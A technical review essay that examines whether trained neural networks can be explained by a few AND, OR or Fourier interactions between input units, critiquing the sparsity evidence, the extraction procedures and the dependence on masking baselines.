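# Do trained neural networks compute through a few simple interactions between inputs?

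## What does it mean to explain a network by a few interactions?

Interaction-based explanation is a method from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of trained neural networks understandable to people. A researcher takes one input, such as a sentence, hides different combinations of its words and records the network's output each time. The researcher then writes each output as a sum of effects that each belong to a particular set of words. If a few dozen effects can reproduce the outputs on a thousand partly hidden versions of the sentence, they give a short description of the network's behaviour on that sentence.

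Two research groups have done most of this work. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University writes the effects as AND and OR relations between parts of the input. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) reported that 10 to 100 AND effects were enough for most of the networks they tried. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) extended the claim to a broad class of networks and tasks. Kannan Ramchandran's group at the University of California, Berkeley, works mainly with the Fourier expansion, a tool from signal processing. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used it in *SPEX* on language-model inputs with up to about 1,000 parts.

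### The value function

The researcher divides the input into n *input units*, such as tokens, words, sentences, image patches or columns of a table, and can keep or hide each one. For any set S of units, the *masked input* keeps the units in S and replaces every other unit with a *baseline*, which is a stand-in for absence such as a mask token, a zero or an average vector. The *value function* v(S) is the network's output on that masked input, as a single number. There are 2^n possible sets, so v has 1,024 values for ten units and about a million for twenty.

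Most networks output more than one number, so researchers have to choose which one to explain. The Shanghai papers on classifiers use the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)). For text generation, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measure how improbable the network's original answer is once parts of the prompt are removed. This choice can determine whether there are any interactions to find. If every word shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, there are no interactions on the log-odds scale, but there generally are some on the probability scale, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity also depends on the baseline, as well as on the network.

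### AND interactions in a three-word phrase

A hypothetical network scores the sentiment of the phrase "not very good" and its parts. It gives 0 for an empty input, "not", "very", "not very" and the whole phrase. It gives 2 for "good", −1 for "not good" and 3 for "very good". Adding up one fixed score per word cannot reproduce these outputs, because "not" scores 0 by itself but lowers the score of "good" by 3.

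An *AND interaction* is what a set of units adds when all of them are present, over and above what its smaller subsets already account for:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The interaction of a single unit is the output with that unit minus the output with nothing. For a pair, it is v(both) − v(one) − v(other) + v(nothing). So "good" gets 2, the pair "not, good" gets −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3, and "very, good" gets 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1. All three words together get 0, because the interactions of the smaller sets already add up to the whole phrase's output, 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Every other set also gets 0. The number of units in a set is the *order* of its interaction, so the network has one nonzero interaction of order 1 and two of order 2.

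The output on any masked input is the sum of the effects of all sets whose members are all unmasked. If only "very good" is left unmasked, the output is 2 + 1 = 3.

The quantity is much older than its use on neural networks. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and the Berkeley group calls it a Möbius coefficient. The Shapley value, a popular way of giving each unit one importance score, splits each AND effect equally among the units in its set. In the example, "not" receives −1.5, "very" 0.5 and "good" 1. These scores add up to the right output for the full phrase, but the scores for "very" and "good" add up to 1.5, while the output for "very good" is 3.

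A real case looks much the same. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) ran the review "Her acting never fails to impress" through BERT, a language model that others had fine-tuned to classify sentiment. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect, and the pair had a strongly positive one, for a total score of +0.98. Removing "never" also removed the pair's effect, and the score fell to −0.96.

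### OR interactions and the Fourier expansion

Some words do the same job as each other. In Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, the example is a film review with the words "boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. An *OR interaction* is an effect that the sum includes whenever at least one unit of a set is present:

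I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(all units except T), summed over all subsets T of S,

for any non-empty S, while the empty set simply gets v(nothing). Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, point out that this is the AND formula with the roles of "masked" and "unmasked" swapped. An OR effect disappears only when every unit in the set does.

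The Fourier expansion uses parities instead. The parity of a set T is +1 if the masked input keeps an even number of T's units and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The *Fourier coefficient* of T is the average of the output multiplied by that parity:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all 2ⁿ sets S,

and v(S) is the sum of (−1)^|S∩T| F(T) over all T. People usually speak of the *degree* of a Fourier coefficient where they would speak of the order of an AND interaction, but both count the units in the set. The big difference is that an AND effect switches on and off, while a parity term contributes to every masked input and only changes sign.

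Here is the invented network in all three forms.

| Set of words | Output when only these remain | AND interaction | OR interaction | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| good | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| not, very | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1 | −3 | 3 | −0.75 |
| very, good | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| not, very, good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

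Describing the same eight outputs takes three AND interactions, four OR interactions or six Fourier coefficients. Individual values are also easy to misread. "Good" has an OR effect of zero, although the score doesn't change unless it is present. "Not" has one of the two largest Fourier coefficients, although adding it alone doesn't change the score. This is because a single unit's coefficient is −½ times the average change in score from adding it, over all combinations of the other units, and adding "not" lowers the score by 1.5 on average.

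### Sparsity depends on the basis

A function is *sparse* if few of its coefficients are non-negligible compared with the number possible. As the table suggests, that is a statement about a function and a basis together. Simple logical functions of d units make the point more starkly:

| Function of d units | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2^d − 1 | 2^d |
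| OR | 2^d − 1 | 1 | 2^d |
| Parity | 2^d | 2^d | 1 |

These all come from multiplying out brackets. If x is 1 when a unit is present and 0 when it is masked, then OR is 1 − (1−x₁)(1−x₂)…(1−x_d), which expands into one product of x's for every non-empty set of units. Parity is (1−2x₁)(1−2x₂)…(1−2x_d), which expands into one product for every set, including the empty one, with coefficients that grow to 2^d in size. Each x is half of one minus that unit's parity, so an AND of d units is a sum of all 2^d parities, each with a weight of size 1/2^d. With ten units, a single OR effect can become 1,023 AND effects without any change in the network.

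*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues for algorithms that work directly with AND terms, because AND functions can need many Fourier terms. The Berkeley group had earlier moved to Fourier terms because of noise. An AND interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent, the error variance grows by a factor of 2^k. A Fourier coefficient averages 2ⁿ outputs, which shrinks the errors. Kang, Butler and colleagues say that the group's earlier AND-based algorithm failed in practice because it amplified noise.

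How bad is the dependence on the basis? Less bad than the table looks, provided that the interactions are also small. The conversion formula in Butler and colleagues is

I(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(S), summed over all sets S that contain T.

If every Fourier coefficient above degree d is zero, then by the formula every AND interaction above order d is zero too. The converse also holds, and the same is true for OR, so the maximum order is the same in all three bases. Converting a term of order d gives at most 2^d terms, so a list of 50 interactions with at most three units each stays below 400 terms in any of the three bases. That is still tiny compared with the 2^20 possible terms when n is 20. The claim that a network has few interactions is as much about the basis as about the network, but if each interaction also involves few units, the claim mostly holds in the other bases too.

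The Shanghai group usually uses both AND and OR effects, and the network's outputs alone do not determine which effects end up on the list. Li and Zhang report that the effects are unique if you use only AND or only OR. With both, there are about twice as many coefficients as outputs, so the researcher has to split the output into an AND part and an OR part, and any split works. Chen and colleagues give a toy function that takes three AND effects and one OR effect under one split and six AND effects under another. The usual remedy is to search for the split with the smallest total of absolute effects. But when Chen and colleagues ran this search twice on the same BERT model and the same sentence, from different starting points, the 100 strongest effects from each run overlapped by only 21%.

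### Exact matching is an identity

Papers from Shanghai emphasize a property called *universal matching*, which means that the interactions add up to the network's output on each of the 2ⁿ masked inputs. Ren, Li and colleagues prove this property and say it guarantees that their graph of AND effects "encodes the same logic" as the network.

The theorem is true for any function v, whether or not v comes from a neural network. For a set T of kept units, the sum of I(S) over all S inside T includes each output v(L) once for every S between L and T, with alternating signs. These terms cancel unless L = T, so the sum equals v(T). If the table held 1,024 random numbers, the 1,024 AND interactions computed from them would still match it exactly, because computing the interactions is only a change of coordinates. The same reasoning applies to OR effects, Fourier coefficients, any AND-OR split and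 any baseline.

So an exact match on "exponentially many" masked inputs is no evidence of simplicity when the list of interactions has exponentially many entries. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues note that a perfect fit is always available without a restriction on the coefficients, and that such a fit fails their criterion of simplicity. Ren, Li and colleagues state exact matching with all 2ⁿ terms as their Theorem 1, but they say that a small subset is enough only in a remark, which they support with experiments. A small subset would not be enough for a table of random numbers, because nearly all of its interactions would be sizeable. It is therefore evidence of simplicity if a trained network needs only its *salient* interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds some threshold. Zhang and colleagues count between about 10 and 79 salient interactions per input on average, depending on the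 model, for inputs of nine or ten units.

### Measuring how well a short list works

Once the list is short, the match is no longer exact and needs a score. *Faithfulness* is the share of variance that the list reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of v from its mean),

with both sums over masked inputs. In practice the researcher draws masks at random, and Kang, Butler and colleagues use 10,000 test masks per input. The word itself causes some confusion, because Li and Zhang call a list faithful when it matches every output exactly. Under that definition the full list is faithful by algebra. Under the R² definition faithfulness is a measurement.

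In the three-word example, the constant and the three largest other Fourier coefficients reach an R² of 0.92. Parities are uncorrelated under uniform random masks, so R² is the sum of the squares of the kept coefficients divided by the sum for all coefficients, leaving out the constant in both. AND terms are correlated, so R² also depends on whether we refit the remaining effects after dropping one. If we keep the effects 2 and −3 and drop the effect of "very good", R² is 0.83. Refitting the remaining two changes the effect of "good" from 2 to 2.5 and raises R² to 0.92. Two papers can therefore report different scores for lists of the same length because only one of them refits.

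R² also averages over masked inputs that are mostly far from the original. If each unit has an even chance of being masked, nearly all masks on a 100-unit input hide between 35 and 65 units. The intact input, which is the one people wanted explained, has almost no weight in the average. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter standard in their theory, requiring the error to stay below a fixed bound on every masked input.

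### Order and context order

A neighbouring line of work uses "order" for something else, and it's easy to mix the two up. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, look only at pairs of units. For a pair i and j and a set S of other units that are present, they take

v(S with both) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S),

and average it over all S with exactly m units. They call m the order of the interaction. Here the name for m will be *context order*, because it counts the bystanders. Order counts the participants.

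For "not" and "good" with nothing else present, the contrast is −3. With "very" present, it is also 0 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −3. So the pair interacts strongly at context order 1, the highest possible with three words, even though the network has no AND interaction of order 3. In general, the contrast in a context S is the sum of the AND effects of all sets made up of i, j and zero or more units from S. A measurement at context order m therefore mixes AND interactions of every order from 2 to m + 2. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), an earlier study of the same pairwise quantity, also derives a connection to the Harsanyi dividend.

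This explains how two seemingly contradictory findings can both be right. Deng and colleagues report that networks represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly and middle-order ones weakly. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, report that high-order interactions in three language models were usually close to zero. For Deng and colleagues, a high-order interaction is between two inputs when many others are present, whereas for Ren, Gao and colleagues it is an AND effect among many inputs.

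### Three claims behind one list

If the measurements hold up, a short list of interactions can reproduce a network's outputs with high faithfulness. Papers differ considerably in how much they conclude from this.

The most modest claim is that, for this sentence masked with this baseline, v has few large coefficients. The masking experiments test this claim directly. It covers 2ⁿ artificial variations on a single example, and Ren, Li and colleagues note that a different input mainly triggers a different set of patterns.

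Having few interactions on each input doesn't make a network a simple function over all inputs, which is a much bigger claim. For example, a function could read only the first two words of a sentence and return an arbitrary stored number for that pair. It would be sparse on any sentence, with at most four AND interactions (none, the first word, the second word, both). But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, its stored table would have 2.5 billion unrelated entries. Separate work studies which functions networks favour over a whole input space, and claims about this need their own evidence. Kang, Butler and colleagues cite the Shanghai group's one-input theorems alongside papers by Valle-Perez and colleagues and by Yang and Salman on general biases of neural networks, as if together they established that value functions are sparse and low-degree.

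A further claim is that the network works internally by detecting these few patterns. Ren, Gao and colleagues first ask whether the knowledge inside a network is symbolic, then narrow the question to whether a few patterns can explain the changes in its output scores, and describe a positive answer as the emergence of symbolic concepts. Narrowing the question is reasonable, but drawing a conclusion about the network's internal knowledge from the answer requires an extra argument, because interactions depend only on the outputs. Our invented network could add up three AND effects, multiply "good" by (2 − 3 × "not" + "very"), or look the answer up in a table with eight rows, and the interactions would be the same in each case. Butler and colleagues rightly separate the two questions. They say that their method identifies which combinations of inputs matter, and they leave the question of how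 the model computes with them to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's neurons and circuits.

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view. They describe the interactions as something the entire network encodes, and suggest that they may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions carry over from one model to another and individual neurons do not. But interactions are calculated from a network's outputs on masked inputs, so any two networks that behave similarly on the same masked inputs will have similar interactions, however differently they are built inside.

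## How few interactions are found when the input has about ten units?

With ten units, a researcher can run the network on all 1,024 masked inputs, compute every interaction exactly and sort them by size. Most of the evidence for sparse AND and OR interactions comes from experiments like this. Researchers stop at about ten because each extra unit doubles the number of runs.

Real inputs have far more than ten parts, so researchers have to choose which parts to treat as units. Ren, Gao and colleagues took passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, cut each one off somewhere after its 30th word, and measured the log-odds that a language model gave to the next word. They used ten meaningful words per passage as units, leaving out punctuation and words like "the". Zhang and colleagues picked ten words or phrases per prompt by hand. For images, they divided the output of an early layer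 into a 5 × 5 grid and used the ten blocks with the highest average activation. For 3D scans of motorbikes, they used nine labelled parts, such as the seat and the front wheel.

### The words nobody masks

Everything outside the chosen ten units stays in place in all 1,024 runs, so in the SQuAD experiment the model always sees at least 20 words of the passage. The experiment therefore measures how ten words interact given the rest of the text, and the rest of the text can change the answer.

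The invented sentiment network from the previous section had three AND effects: 2 for "good", −3 for "not, good" and 1 for "very, good". Suppose we choose only "not" and "good" as units and leave "very" in place. The outputs are now 0 for "very", 0 for "not very", 3 for "very good" and 0 for the whole phrase, which gives effects of 3 for "good" and −3 for "not, good". The list has two effects instead of three because the effect of "very, good" is now counted in the effect of "good". In general, when some words are always left in place, the measured AND effect of a set is its own full-input effect plus the full-input effects of that set joined with each possible group of those words. An effect listed as a pair may therefore depend on a third word that was never masked.

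Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave multiple-choice questions to 50 open language models. They treated the words of the question and the options as units, and template words such as "Answer:" as background. They changed only the formatting of the template, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60–80% of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. An interaction counted as unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay, eggs" barely changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the effect of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Some of this instability may come from the extraction procedure, which can give different lists for the same model and sentence.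 A short list describes ten units in one exact setting, and it's risky to read it as a description of how the model handles those words in general.

### From 1,024 outputs to a list of effects

Li and Zhang introduced the usual way to extract AND and OR effects together, and Ren, Gao and colleagues describe it in detail:

1. Record the output v(S) for each masked input S.
2. Split each output into two parts, v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S). There is one free number γ(S) for each masked input.
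3. Compute AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second, using the formulas from the previous section.
4. Adjust all the γ(S) until the sum of the absolute values of the effects is as small as possible.
5. Sort the effects by absolute size and call those above a threshold salient.

Suppose a review's score falls to −2 if it contains "boring", "disappointing" or both. Putting the whole output in the AND part gives effects of −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, so the absolute effects total 6. Putting it all in the OR part gives a single effect of −2. The minimisation in step 4 selects the OR description because its total is only 2. It penalises the absolute size of effects instead of their number because the number is very hard to minimise directly, and penalising absolute size tends to push small effects to zero, as in LASSO regression.

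Because AND effects amplify noise, Ren, Gao and colleagues also subtract an adjustable error term from each output before splitting it. This term can be at most 4% of the difference between the output on the full input and the output with all ten units masked. Zhang and colleagues allow for error by minimising the total absolute effect while requiring the list to match every masked output to within a tolerance. They set this tolerance at 2% of the average difference between the outputs on full and fully masked inputs, and also use it as the threshold for salience.

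### The counts

The experiment comes from two 2023 papers, one by Ren, Li and colleagues at the computer-vision conference CVPR and the other, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, by Li and Zhang at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Ren, Gao and colleagues repeated Li and Zhang's experiments on networks for tabular data, handwritten digits, faces and 3D shapes, using between 50 and 500 inputs per dataset. On every dataset, a few effects were large and the rest declined towards zero.

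They then studied three language models, starting from the first 1,000 SQuAD passages. Here an effect counted as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest effect on the same input. They counted only AND effects, so the choice of split did not affect the counts, although they still used the error term. They also reported counts separately for "monotone" passages, where the average output never falls as more of the ten words become visible, because their theorem covers only those. The last column below is the weighted average of the two groups.

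| Model | Monotone passages | Salient effects, monotone | Salient effects, other | Salient effects, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29.1 | 42.7 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.7 | 79.7 | 55.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.2 | 65.9 | 34.6 |

The paper's main comparison gives 29, 51 and 30 salient interactions out of 1,024. These figures must come from the monotone passages, because the averages over all passages are higher. The difference between the two sets of averages is modest, and even the group with the highest average has under 8% of the possible interactions. But the counts vary widely between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation on monotone passages is 52, nearly twice the mean of 29, so a minority of passages must have far more salient interactions than the mean.

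The passages were also not a random sample of text. Ren, Gao and colleagues discarded those where the model predicted a word like "the", and those where unmasking the ten words raised the log-odds by less than a set amount (1 for OPT, 2 for LLaMA and 3 for Aquila). This is a sensible way to find passages where there is something to explain, but it also removes those where irregularities would be largest compared with the signal, and I would expect those to have the longest lists.

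Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest version of the experiment, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 sentences and 100 motorbike scans. They tested four image classifiers, the point-cloud network PointNet, and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This experiment produced the averages mentioned earlier, which ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 salient effects depending on the model, out of 2,048 possible AND and OR effects (1,024 for PointNet, which had nine units). The number of salient effects did not clearly rise or fall with model size. These counts aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table because the threshold and the set of candidate effects differ.

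Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a short list of effects reproduces the outputs. The 100 strongest effects, plus a constant correction for each input, reached an R² of 0.997 ± 0.002 across models. This fit is excellent, but the list is longer than the average salient list for any of the models, so the R² doesn't measure how well the salient effects alone reproduce the outputs. The formula also sums the squared errors over all inputs before dividing, so inputs whose outputs vary a lot dominate the score, and a poor fit on an input with little variation would barely lower it.

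Two other papers from 2026 test newer language models, but in less detail. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 20 random inputs to test four combinations of model and dataset, with Llama 2, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They pooled the effects from all inputs, divided them by the largest effect in the pool and plotted them in order. Most were close to zero. But one input with a very large effect would make all the others look sparser, so the plot is weaker evidence than a count for each input. They also attribute to Ren, Gao and colleagues a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions, higher than the averages in the table.

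Qin and colleagues report that the strongest 3% or 5% of effects closely match the outputs on all masked inputs. With ten units, 3% of the AND and OR effects is about 60. But 3% can also be hundreds of effects. Their example question about animals has 13 units, counting the four options, and 3% of its 16,384 possible effects is about 490.

### Do the same interactions recur across inputs?

If the interactions are real patterns that the network has learned, many of them should also appear on similar inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues give an example from a network that classifies 3D shapes. On motorbikes, the interaction between the light and the front wheel usually had a positive effect, while the interaction among the front wheel, back frame and mid frame usually had a negative effect.

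Zhang and colleagues took 50 photographs of people with eyeglasses from the CelebA dataset, divided each face into nine parts, and made a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, the dictionary contained 83.0% of the salient interactions in a photograph. For 100 motorbikes from the ShapeNet dataset, the figure was 68.7%.

If most salient effects involve only one or two parts, a dictionary of 100 effects will have high coverage even if different photographs have quite different effects. Nine parts form just 45 sets of one or two, which makes 90 effects when AND and OR are counted separately, so the dictionary has room for all of them. A random dictionary of 100 would cover only about 10% of the 1,024 possible effects. A fairer comparison would be a dictionary of the smallest sets, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. Their measure also ignores the sign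 of an effect, so "left eye, nose" counts as recurring even if it is evidence for eyeglasses in one photograph and against them in another. They describe no separate set of test images, so they seem to have tested the dictionary on the same photographs they used to build it.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for transfer. They say that if each input had its own salient interactions, the network would have to contain an enormous number of patterns. This makes transfer more plausible but doesn't prove it, because they don't show that a large network couldn't store that many patterns.

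### How much of the sparsity comes from the procedure?

Some sparsity is guaranteed in advance, because the researcher has about twice as many effects as outputs and looks for a list of effects whose absolute values have a small sum. Minimising such a sum under linear constraints always has a best solution with no more nonzero terms than constraints. So even if the 1,024 outputs were random numbers, some optimal list would have at least half of its 2,048 effects exactly zero.

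The error term also helps bring high-order effects close to zero. An AND effect of order 10 adds and subtracts all 1,024 outputs, so correcting each output by 4% of the difference between the full and fully masked outputs could change the effect by up to 41 times that difference. The same corrections enter all the other effects, so nobody can use them to remove one effect at will. Still, near-zero high-order effects are less informative after the corrections than before them.

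None of this is enough to explain the measured counts. If the outputs were independent draws from a normal distribution, then by a rough calculation 600 to 700 of the 1,024 AND effects would pass the 5% threshold before any error correction, compared with an average of 30 to 55 for the language models. The measured R² is even less likely to arise by chance. By a rough counting argument, the best 100 of the 2,048 effects would almost never reproduce more than about 70% of the variance in 1,024 random numbers. Trained networks are clearly different from random tables on these inputs.

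But random tables are a weak baseline, because any function that changes fairly gradually as units are removed might do well on this test, whether or not it has been learned. With ten units, a complete pairwise model has only 56 terms (one constant, ten single-unit effects and 45 pairs), so it fits in a list of 100. The obvious comparison is with an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights, using the same inputs, tolerance and threshold to extract its interactions.

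The experiments described here include no such control and no random functions. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that interactions would not be sparse if the outputs contained random noise, but they don't test this. They also trained a small network to tell whether a ten-digit binary sequence has an odd or even number of ones, a task that should need very many AND effects. They report how steeply that network's output falls under masking, but not how many salient interactions it has.

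The closest thing to an untrained baseline comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tracked an image classifier as it trained from scratch. Early in training, its medium- and high-order effects weakened while its low-order effects grew. This suggests that training changes the interactions, at least at first. But the curves show the relative strength of each order, so we can't tell from them whether the untrained network would already have counted as sparse.

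Another control needs no extra runs of the network. A researcher could shuffle the 1,024 recorded outputs among masked inputs that keep the same number of units, then extract the interactions again. This would preserve how the average output rises as units return, but remove any information about which units matter. If the shuffled outputs also gave short lists, the low counts would be weak evidence that the network relies on specific patterns.

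The untrained network matters most for the Shanghai group's preferred explanation. Ren, Gao and colleagues say that the essential reason for sparsity is the task, not the network's architecture. A network with random weights has not learned any task, so if it also had 30 to 50 salient interactions per input, that would be strong evidence against their explanation.

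## Does the result depend on how an input is masked?

The counts also depend on what the researchers put in place of a masked unit. The formulas come from game theory, where an absent player doesn't take part. But a network needs a number in every position of its input, and whatever number the researchers put there also affects the output.

### What can stand for absence?

The simplest baseline is zero, which in an image usually means black. A black square hides a white wall but leaves a black tyre unchanged. When a unit already equals its baseline, masking it changes nothing, so every AND interaction that includes it is zero, however much the network relies on it.

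Another common baseline is the average over the dataset. In a column of 0s and 1s, the average might be 0.7, a value that no row contains. In photographs, averages look like grey patches. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that such patches can form new edges. Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves coarse shapes and colours visible.

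To mask a word, researchers replace it with a mask token or replace its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. A mask token suits BERT, whose original training data contained such tokens, but most text generators have no token for a missing word. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed embedding that is meant to carry no information. For photographs, they put a fixed vector into an early layer of the network instead of changing the pixels. For 3D scans, they move all the points of a masked part to the centre of the object, so a motorbike without its front wheel has an extra clump of points in the middle.

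Researchers can also fill the gap with values from other examples in the dataset and average the output over many draws.

The absence of an input has a more natural meaning in board games. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) treats the stones as units and masks a stone by taking it off the board, which leaves an empty point, a normal part of Go. But players take turns, so black and white usually have similar numbers of stones, and removing stones at random often upsets that balance.

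### One function, three baselines

Suppose a network multiplies its three inputs, v = x₁x₂x₃, and we want to explain its output at (1, 1, 1). If masking an input replaces it with a baseline b, the AND effect of a set of k inputs is (1−b)^k × b^(3−k).

| Baseline | Effect of each single unit | Effect of each pair | Effect of all three | Effects above 5% of the largest | R² of the best additive model |
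|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 7 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.997 |

With a baseline of 0, the product is zero unless all three units are present, which gives one AND interaction of size 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the output starts at 0.125 and doubles each time a unit is restored. Describing this takes seven interactions of 0.125 each, plus a constant of 0.125. The function is the same, but it seems less sparse, and most of its interactions involve fewer than three units.

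The last column gives the faithfulness of a model with only a constant and one effect per unit. Moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the list of AND effects but makes this additive model much better. With a baseline of 0.9, the additive model is almost perfect, because masking hardly changes the input and most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small change. Masking all three units then lowers the output only from 1 to 0.73. R² doesn't measure how mild the masking was, because it divides the error by the variance of the outputs, which has also shrunk. A high R² for a list of low-order effects is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how much masking changed the output.

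Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove a more general version. Their function multiplies factors of the form (x − δ), where each unit has its own δ. If every baseline equals its δ, the function has one AND effect. If m baselines differ, it can have up to 2^m effects, counting the constant when every baseline differs. One of their test functions is a product of five inputs. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), changing the baseline from 0 to 0.5 turns its single order-5 effect into 31 equal effects, only one of which has order 5.

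Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an importance score. In another of their examples, the function is (x − 2)(y − 3) and the input is (3, 4). The Shapley values of x and y are both 0.5 when the baselines are 2 for x and 3 for y, but they become −1 for x and 0 for y when both baselines are 1.

### Changing the baseline on trained networks

Ren, Li and colleagues tested a small change of baseline on a five-layer network for TV-news data. They started with each column's average and let an optimiser move it by up to a tenth of the column's standard deviation to reduce the total absolute effect. On 20 inputs, the adjusted baselines usually gave fewer effects that were strong relative to the largest one. They show this in a histogram, so it's hard to say how many effects dropped out. Still, a visible change from such small adjustments suggests that the counts are sensitive to the baseline.

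Ren, Zhou and colleagues compared larger changes on 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid, masked some cells at random and added up the absolute interaction effects in the masked image. To get a score, they subtracted the total for an image of white noise and divided the result by the total for the original image. A low score means masking removed most of the original interactions without creating many new ones.

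| Masking method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Sampled to fit the visible cells | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the standard methods, masking with the average did best on digits and worst on photographs, so none of them is a safe default, even for images. The learned baseline did better than all of them on both, but it was trained to reduce interaction effects, which gives it an advantage on a test that adds up those effects.

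The score of 1.17 for zero on digits is odd. If the same baseline were used to mask the image and to measure interactions in the masked image, the score could not exceed 1, because masking a unit would remove the effects that include it and leave the others unchanged. The excess must therefore come from a second baseline or from approximation error, since 64 cells are far too many for an exact calculation.

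The experiment does not show how the masking method affects the number of salient interactions or their orders in a large language model. With ten units, this would be easy to check alongside the counts in the previous section.

### Does learning the baseline solve the problem?

Ren, Zhou and colleagues propose treating an input as absent when it is set to the baseline value that leaves the fewest salient interactions. They argue that a wrong baseline breaks one high-order interaction into many low-order ones, as in the product example, so the shortest list of interactions is probably the most accurate.

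Counting every interaction takes too much computation, so the method instead adds one unit to a small set of other units and measures how much the output changes. That change is the sum of the AND effects that combine the new unit with members of the small set, so it contains only low-order effects. Gradient descent then adjusts the baselines to make these changes small.

On 100 artificial functions with known baselines of 0 or 1, this method picked the right value about 98% of the time. In a separate test, it gave correct Shapley values for every unit, compared with 83% for a zero baseline and 73% for an average baseline. But the correct answers were defined by the method's own principle, that the right baseline gives the fewest interactions. The tests therefore show that the optimiser finds the baseline defined as correct, but they can't show that the definition is right.

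In one of their examples, a function includes the term −4.52x₈, and the input has x₈ = 0. They say that x₈ should get a Shapley value of zero, and they count the average baseline's value of 2.26 as an error. But the average of x₈ is 0.5 in this calculation, and an input with x₈ = 0 scores 2.26 higher than the same input with x₈ = 0.5. So 2.26 is correct as a comparison with the average, and zero is the right answer only if we have already decided that 0 means absent.

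Sparsity alone also can't define absence. For a single input, the baseline with the fewest interactions is the input itself, because masking then changes nothing and only the constant is left. Ren, Li and colleagues prevent this by keeping the baseline close to the average, and Ren, Zhou and colleagues can prevent it by learning one baseline for many inputs. But in one experiment, the second group's initial baseline was an adversarial image of a digit, one with small changes designed to fool the network. Learning moved the baseline towards the original digit, reducing the distance between them from 2.33 to 0.43 for one network. The group counts this as a success because it undid the adversarial changes. Still, a baseline close to an intact digit is a strange result for a method that is supposed to find what absence looks like.

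The shortest list may not be unique either. Ren, Zhou and colleagues give a function in which the same variable appears as (a − 0.5) in one product and (a + 0.5) in another. A baseline of 0.5 simplifies the first product and −0.5 simplifies the second, so they accept both baselines as optimal.

The learning method is also in tension with the rest of the group's work. It suppresses low-order effects, and Ren, Zhou and colleagues say that correct baselines lead to sparse, high-order patterns. But Ren, Gao and colleagues treat high-order effects as unusual and a sign of overfitting. Both can be right about their own experiments, since the order of an interaction depends partly on the baseline. That dependence makes it risky to treat low order as a property of the network alone.

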